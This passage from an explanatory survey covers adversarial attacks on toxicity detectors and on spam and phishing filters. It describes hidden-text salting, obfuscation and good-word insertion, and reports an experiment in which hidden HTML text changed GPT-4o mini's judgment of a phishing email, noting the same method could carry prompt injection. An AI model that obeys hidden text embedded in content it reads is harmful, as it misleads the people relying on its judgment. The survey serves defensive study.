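| With texts from five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 |

The second row shows a large gain without any loss of ordinary accuracy. The third is more surprising, because the classifier had not trained on ToxicTrap. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. The attack programs use similar edits, so the result is little evidence that the classifier would withstand an attacker who rewrites a message freely. The broader training also made the classifier worse at judging unaltered tweets.

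Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the weakness inside the detector by switching off individual attention heads, the components a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Switching off a single head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked comments by up to 70.4 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered comments by at most 0.6. This method matched or outperformed adversarial training on one collection, but adding training data worked better on the other.

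### Harmless speech that looks abusive

An attacker may instead want a detector to flag harmless speech, so that a platform deletes it or closes the author's account. The experiments above attack only texts that were supposed to be abusive, so they don't measure this danger.

Adding a swear word is sometimes enough to make a detector rate harmless text as toxic. When Gröndahl and colleagues added one, Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 for "You are great" and from 0.06 to 0.85 for "I am so tired". *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* had also found high scores for harmless phrases. Gröndahl and colleagues also tested five two-class detectors on offensive but non-hateful tweets. Four of them accepted only 23 to 40% of the tweets. The fifth accepted 89%, but mainly because many of the words weren't in its vocabulary and it associated unknown words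 with harmless text.

These errors complicate the advice to look only for signs of hate, because a detector that treats swearing as one would flag even more harmless posts. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore also suggest ignoring swear words that appear on their own.

*HateVersarial* (Grolman, Binyamini and colleagues, 2022) attacked detectors that judge users from data about them, either to protect a hateful user or to make a normal user look hateful. The attack succeeded 75% of the time without knowledge of the detector and 88% with full knowledge. An outsider could use it against someone else only if the detector relies on data that outsiders can influence. An attacker usually can't add a swear word to another person's post, but may be able to provoke that person into using one, file false reports or fabricate reviewer feedback.

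This error can also harm people when nobody is attacking. When Becker and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best overall F1, all but one of their detectors wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. One of the harmless texts expressed happiness at being gay. They report 508 false alarms and 87 correct detections for Perspective, but the exact ratio is doubtful because the collection contains only about 230 texts per group. The problem disappeared with the original study's thresholds.

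Minority groups can also be worse off when detectors miss abuse. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that detectors' vulnerability to attack differed between groups, so disguised abuse of some groups is more likely to go undetected. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more of that abuse, but it could also remove more of what members of those groups write about themselves.

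## Attacks on spam and phishing detection

A spammer or phisher gains nothing from getting past a filter unless the recipient acts on the message. Tang and Li therefore describe spam detection as having two layers, the filter and the person who judges what it lets through.

Spam has to contain an offer the recipient understands and a working way to accept it, usually a link. It can look strange, since the sender mails many people and needs only a few replies. Phishing also needs a link or a reply address, but it has to look like it came from a particular sender, such as the recipient's bank. A bank doesn't usually misspell its own name or add unrelated words after its signature. Visible obfuscation and visible good words therefore do more harm to a phishing attempt than to spam, even if they work equally well against the filter.

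The changes that best fool a spam filter can also be the easiest for the reader to notice. Tang and Li's magic words worked best at the top of a message, where a recipient would see them first, and had little effect at the end, where fewer people would notice them. The same method produced 69 magic words for a collection of text messages, but Tang and Li didn't try them because adding so many would have changed such short messages too much.

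### Hiding edits in the formatting

Formatted email lets the attacker avoid this trade-off. The attacker can write a message in HTML, the language of web pages, and use CSS to set the colour, size and position of the text. The recipient's mail program applies this formatting when it displays the message, but a simple filter strips it out and classifies all the text, including any that the recipient can't see.

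Suppose a spammer puts invisible characters inside "free", "prize" and "click" and adds an invisible "meeting". The small filter no longer detects the three suspicious words but does detect the good one, so the message's likelihood ratio falls from 400 to 0.2, a spam probability of about 17%. The recipient still sees only "free prize click", correctly spelt. This is especially useful to phishers, who can combine obfuscation with good words without visibly changing their imitation of a bank's email.

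Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells email filters, calls the technique hidden text salting and monitored it from March 2024 to July 2025. Most of the hidden material was in the body of the email. Attackers also put it in HTML attachments and, less often, in the header or the preheader, the line of preview text that an inbox shows after the subject. It seemed to serve several purposes:

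- **Breaking up keywords.** Attackers put random or zero-width characters inside brand names and other words that a filter might look for.
- **Adding harmless content.** A fake PayPal message contained a hidden sentence about an order, and a phishing email in the name of a health insurer had a line about soup recipes in its preheader.
- **Misleading language detection.** A phishing email in English contained hidden French words, which confused the part of Microsoft's filter that identifies the language. A filter that relies on this step may then judge the email by the wrong rules.
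- **Obstructing file analysis.** Irrelevant comments inside the code of an attachment made it harder for a program to decode the link.

Some attackers also added large numbers of invisible HTML tags, apparently in case the filter used tags as features. The researchers inferred these purposes from the emails and did not report success rates.

They also tried hidden text on a language model, GPT-4o mini, giving it the full source of a phishing email about an expiring password. The model rated the email neutral, but a small hidden addition changed its answer to positive. Another changed its description of the email from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Two hand-made examples don't show how often this would work, but they suggest that a language model that reads the source needs the same protection as an older filter. An attacker could use the same hiding places for prompt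 injection.

Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. The comparison is rough because it covers only 30 July to 1 September 2025 and uses emails that customers had reclassified, which are unlikely to be typical. It also counts every email with certain style settings, whatever they hide, and legitimate newsletters use these settings to hide tracking images and alternative layouts for different screens. The researchers conclude that hidden irrelevant text is very largely confined to spam, but they didn't count it separately.

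### What spammers hid between 2003 and 2018

In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), Betts, Biddle and colleagues examined hidden text in an archive of spam sent to decoy addresses. They excluded emails without HTML, non-English emails and those they couldn't display reliably, for instance because the images were stored elsewhere. That left about 1.2 million of the 8.3 million emails from 2003 to 2018.

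They made two lists of words for each email. The "mail filter view" contains all the text in the source once the formatting is gone. For the "recipient view", a browser displayed the email and character-recognition software read the words from the screen. If A and B are the sets of words in the two views, their Jaccard distance is

d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance d is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. If a spammer hides four good words in an email that reads "free prize click", the views share three of seven words, so d is about 0.57. If an email has 100 different words and the spammer disrupts one, the views share 99 of 101 and d is about 0.02. A hidden paragraph therefore stands out, while a disrupted word is hard to distinguish from a mistake by the character-recognition software.

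Betts and colleagues then inspected 984 emails by hand and found hidden content in 370. They had chosen the sample to cover different years, lengths and distances, so the result doesn't mean that 38% of all spam has hidden content. The average distance was 0.22 for emails with hidden content and 0.07 for the others. The table shows what the spammers had hidden, with some emails counted more than once.

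| Hidden material | Emails | Of these, with another kind as well | Closest attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraphs | 214 | 43 | Good words |
| Characters that disrupt suspicious words | 186 | 47 | Obfuscation |
| Single words inserted into sentences | 23 | 15 | Good words |

Hidden good words and hidden obfuscation were almost equally common. Many of the paragraphs came from books or websites. One email from 2007 displayed a greeting and a link, but also contained fragments of a programming book in white letters on a white background. Such a passage supplies many ordinary words, but there is no sign that the spammer chose them for their effect on a filter.

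Inserted words don't appear in the sample after 2011. Betts and colleagues suggest that they were less effective, or that choosing them required too much knowledge of the filter. An inserted word can break up a suspicious phrase, which helps only against a filter that looks for phrases. The small filter scores each word separately, so it would still count every word of the phrase.

The most common way to hide text was to make its colour match the background (264 emails), followed by making it tiny (218). Spammers often combined the two, because invisible text of normal size leaves a conspicuous gap. The archive does not show how often spammers succeeded in evading filters, because the decoy addresses accepted every email.

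To defend against this, Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before classifying the email. In the small filter, this would return the earlier example's ratio to 400, because it would restore the three suspicious words and remove "meeting". Visible misspellings are harder to repair.

Invisible text is hard for a program to identify. Text can inherit its colour from one part of the source and its background from another, so the program has to combine many settings to determine whether a person could read it. Betts and colleagues display every email and read the text from the screen, but they consider this method too slow for a working filter. Mail programs also differ in the settings they support. If the filter and the recipient's mail program interpret an email differently, an attacker may be able to hide text from one and not the other.

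### Six spam filters under the same attacks

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* directly compares different kinds of edit on three public email collections, SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007. Field studies can't measure how much each kind of edit helps emails get past a filter, because nobody knows which emails would have passed without it.

The researchers built six neural filters. They trained five of them only on the spam collections: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer that gives some words more influence, a convolutional network, a small transformer and a dense network, which connects every input to every unit of the next layer. The sixth, DistilBERT, is a smaller version of BERT that was already trained on general text.

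They chose which words to alter with three scoring functions. If F is the spam score that a filter gives to a text, the functions are:

- **Replace-one score:** F(whole message) − F(message with the word replaced by an unknown token). This measures how much the word contributes in its context.
- **Spam weight:** F(the word alone).
- **Attention weight:** the influence that the attention layer gives the word.

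Spam weights worked best. When the researchers deleted the chosen words from the Enron emails, the average accuracy of the six filters fell to 78.3% with spam weights, compared with 93.3% with replace-one scores and 93.8% with attention weights. Computing spam weights also took less than a minute and one query per word, whereas computing replace-one scores took hours.

Surprisingly, the method that ignores context did better, possibly because a message often contains more evidence of spam than the filter needs. Deleting "free" from "free prize click" lowers the small filter's spam probability by only 0.02, although "free" alone scores 0.91. In a longer spam message, every replace-one score may be so close to zero that the ranking becomes unreliable.

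The table shows accuracy on the Enron emails when the attacked words were chosen by spam weight. The character edits changed 30% of the characters in each chosen word.

| Filter | No attack | Word replaced by unknown token | Word deleted | Characters inserted | Letters swapped | Synonym | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 85.1% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
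| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Small transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 93.8% | 97.2% |

Nearly all the extra mistakes were spam classified as ham. About half of the test emails were spam, so the LSTM's accuracy of 55.4% means it caught only about one spam message in ten. The researchers had computed the spam weights on the LSTM, which helps explain why it did so badly. But the same words also made the other five filters less accurate, so a spammer could choose words using their own filter and then use them against others.

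Some of the most damaging edits are impractical. A spammer can't send an unknown token. The nearest equivalent is a spelling that isn't in the filter's vocabulary, so the results for unknown tokens roughly indicate how effective obfuscation could be against a filter that looks up whole words. Deleting the words that most suggest spam may also remove the offer. The researchers acknowledge that some emails would need too many changes to be practical, and that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam.

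Inserting characters did slightly more damage than deleting the words for five of the filters, and much more for DistilBERT. It also leaves the words in the message, and the recipient sees no change if the sender hides the inserted characters with formatting. This matches the 186 emails with disrupted words in the archive.

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the filters could withstand rewording, because many of the chosen words had no synonym in the list and the program left them unchanged. The same applies to antonyms, which also change the message. If "free" becomes "expensive", the email may still count as unsolicited bulk mail, but it no longer makes the spammer's offer, so getting it past the filter would be of little use to the spammer.

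In the sentence-level test, accuracy stayed between 91.2% and 98.4% when the researchers added a ham sentence to each spam email, but fell to between 56.0% and 86.4% when they added a spam sentence to each legitimate one. These figures exclude the convolutional network and the LSTM with attention, whose reported results conflict. The test that added spam sentences to legitimate email matters less for security, because a spammer can't usually edit other people's mail.

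Adding a ham sentence was much less effective here than adding magic words to the beginning of a message was in Tang and Li's study. The magic words may have worked partly by pushing the spam past the 32 tokens that the filter read, whereas the five filters trained from scratch here read 350 tokens of each email. The two studies also chose their additions differently, which may also explain some of the difference.

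### Mail unlike the training data

Even without an attack, a filter can fail badly on mail that differs from its training data. Tang and Li measured this in cross-collection tests that they describe as poisoning. After two rounds of training, GPT-2 and BERT missed at most 3.4% of spam and blocked at most 2.1% of ham on the collections they had learned from. The table shows some results on unfamiliar collections.

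| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-2, spam missed | GPT-2, ham blocked | BERT, spam missed | BERT, ham blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | Enron | 32.2% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| Enron | LingSpam | 6.1% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Enron | Text messages | 2.0% | 71.2% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Text messages | Enron | 49.3% | 43.3% | 57.2% | 36.6% |

BERT caught every spam text message but also blocked four fifths of the legitimate ones, so its perfect score on spam doesn't show that it works well as a filter. It had apparently learned that legitimate messages look like office email and treated most other writing as spam. Such a filter would look extremely robust in an attack study that reported only missed spam.

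The same problem affects a test of machine-written mail in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, which ran 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5 through the filters trained on Enron. DistilBERT classified 71.0% correctly, but the other five classified only 32.2 to 45.6% correctly, worse than guessing. The paper's discussion attributes much of this to missed spam, while its detailed counts suggest that the filters blocked legitimate emails, so it is unclear which mistake was more common.

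The researchers call this a paragraph-level attack, but the emails GPT-3.5 wrote weren't meant to get past a filter, and half of them weren't spam. The poor results are probably due more to the age of the training data than to any attack, since Enron's staff wrote their emails around 2000. DistilBERT may have done better because it had already been trained on a wider range of writing. A filter trained on current mail, including some written by machines, could perform very differently.

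### Phishing detectors and spelling correction

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of obfuscation in phishing emails in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They trained five kinds of classifier on 24,000 phishing emails from public archives and 96,000 legitimate emails from Enron, then tested the classifiers on emails from later periods.

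Each classifier had two versions. One used basic cleaning, which converted text to lower case, removed punctuation and numbers, and replaced each link with a general marker. The other used full cleaning, which also corrected spelling and separated words that ran together. The spelling corrector could change up to two characters in a word.

Full cleaning had mixed effects on the later emails, although Kulal and colleagues conclude that it consistently improved detection. It raised the F1 of all five classifiers that used TF-IDF features but lowered the F1 of the best classifier overall, a neural network that used word vectors, from 86.6% to 84.4%. The share of phishing emails that the network caught rose from 90.1% to 93.1%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 83.4% to 77.2%. Correcting every email apparently made some legitimate ones look more like phishing.

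The benefit was much clearer under attack. Kulal and colleagues ran TextAttack's character-based programs on 498 phishing emails, cleaned the emails that had fooled a classifier, and classified them again. The table shows the results of DeepWordBug against three of the classifiers and omits the other two because their counts are inconsistent. Percentages are shares of the phishing emails that the classifier had recognised before the attack.

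| Classifier | Basic version, fooled by attack | Still fooled after basic cleaning | Full version, fooled by attack | Still fooled after full cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 81.3% | 97.3% | 5.6% |
| Random forest | 60.2% | 50.8% | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Neural network | 69.1% | 56.5% | 94.7% | 10.6% |

Spelling correction undid most of the successful attacks, while basic cleaning undid few. But the attack program ran without the corrector and stopped as soon as an uncleaned email fooled the classifier. A real attacker who suspected a spelling corrector could look for edits that survive it, such as misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word. The figures after full cleaning therefore probably overstate the protection it gives.

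The figures before cleaning may also exaggerate the danger, because few people would trust a security notice from their bank with as many misspellings as DeepWordBug introduced, though Kulal and colleagues didn't test this on readers. To fool the neural network, DeepWordBug altered 27% of the words in the basic version and 18% in the full version. The Pruthi program makes at most one change in a word and limits the number of altered words, so its messages are closer to what a phisher could risk sending. It changed 5 to 7% of the words and fooled the same network only 6.1% of the time in the basic version and 11.7% in the full version.

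Language models can write convincing emails, so a phisher has little reason to misspell anything visibly. Poor grammar and spelling used to help both filters and recipients recognise phishing, but a machine-written email may have no such errors, which leaves nothing for spelling correction to fix. Kulal and colleagues describe their classifiers as resilient to phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama, but they also cite an experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. The outcome presumably depends on the prompt as well as the detector, since a model can write either a typical phishing email or one that resembles ordinary office mail.

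### What a change of wording leaves untouched

All three laboratory studies tested filters that classify mainly by wording. Kulal and colleagues replaced every link with the same marker, the comparison of six filters removed links, and Tang and Li used only the subject and body. A mail service also has information that rewording the message doesn't change: which server delivered it, which domain it claims to come from and where its links lead.

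Suppose the small filter also recognised the link's domain, and that this domain was 50 times as common in spam as in ham. The message with three disrupted words and a hidden "meeting" would then have a ratio of 10 instead of 0.2, and the filter would block it. The spammer could still get it through by adding two more good words, which would lower the ratio to 0.4. SpamAssassin avoids this weakness by limiting how much the wording can change the total score, as it did against Karlberger and colleagues' synonyms.

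Mail services can also check the sender. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. If a phisher sends an email in a bank's name from an unlisted server and without a valid signature, the mail service can treat it as suspicious however well it is written.

These checks limit text attacks, but attackers can evade them too. Kulal and colleagues mention weaknesses in SPF and DKIM that allow forged senders, and links that use misspelt domains or misleading subdomains. A phisher can also register a domain that resembles a bank's and set up SPF and DKIM correctly for it. The email then passes both checks, because they confirm only which domain sent it, not whether the domain's owner is honest. An email from a stolen account may even have a good sender reputation.

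Reputation checks are more effective against spam than against targeted phishing. A spammer has to send many messages, so the server and the link soon get a bad reputation, and replacing them costs money. Someone who sends a single email to a company's accounts department may leave no record. The filter then has to rely more on the wording, which the phisher can write carefully enough to convince the recipient.
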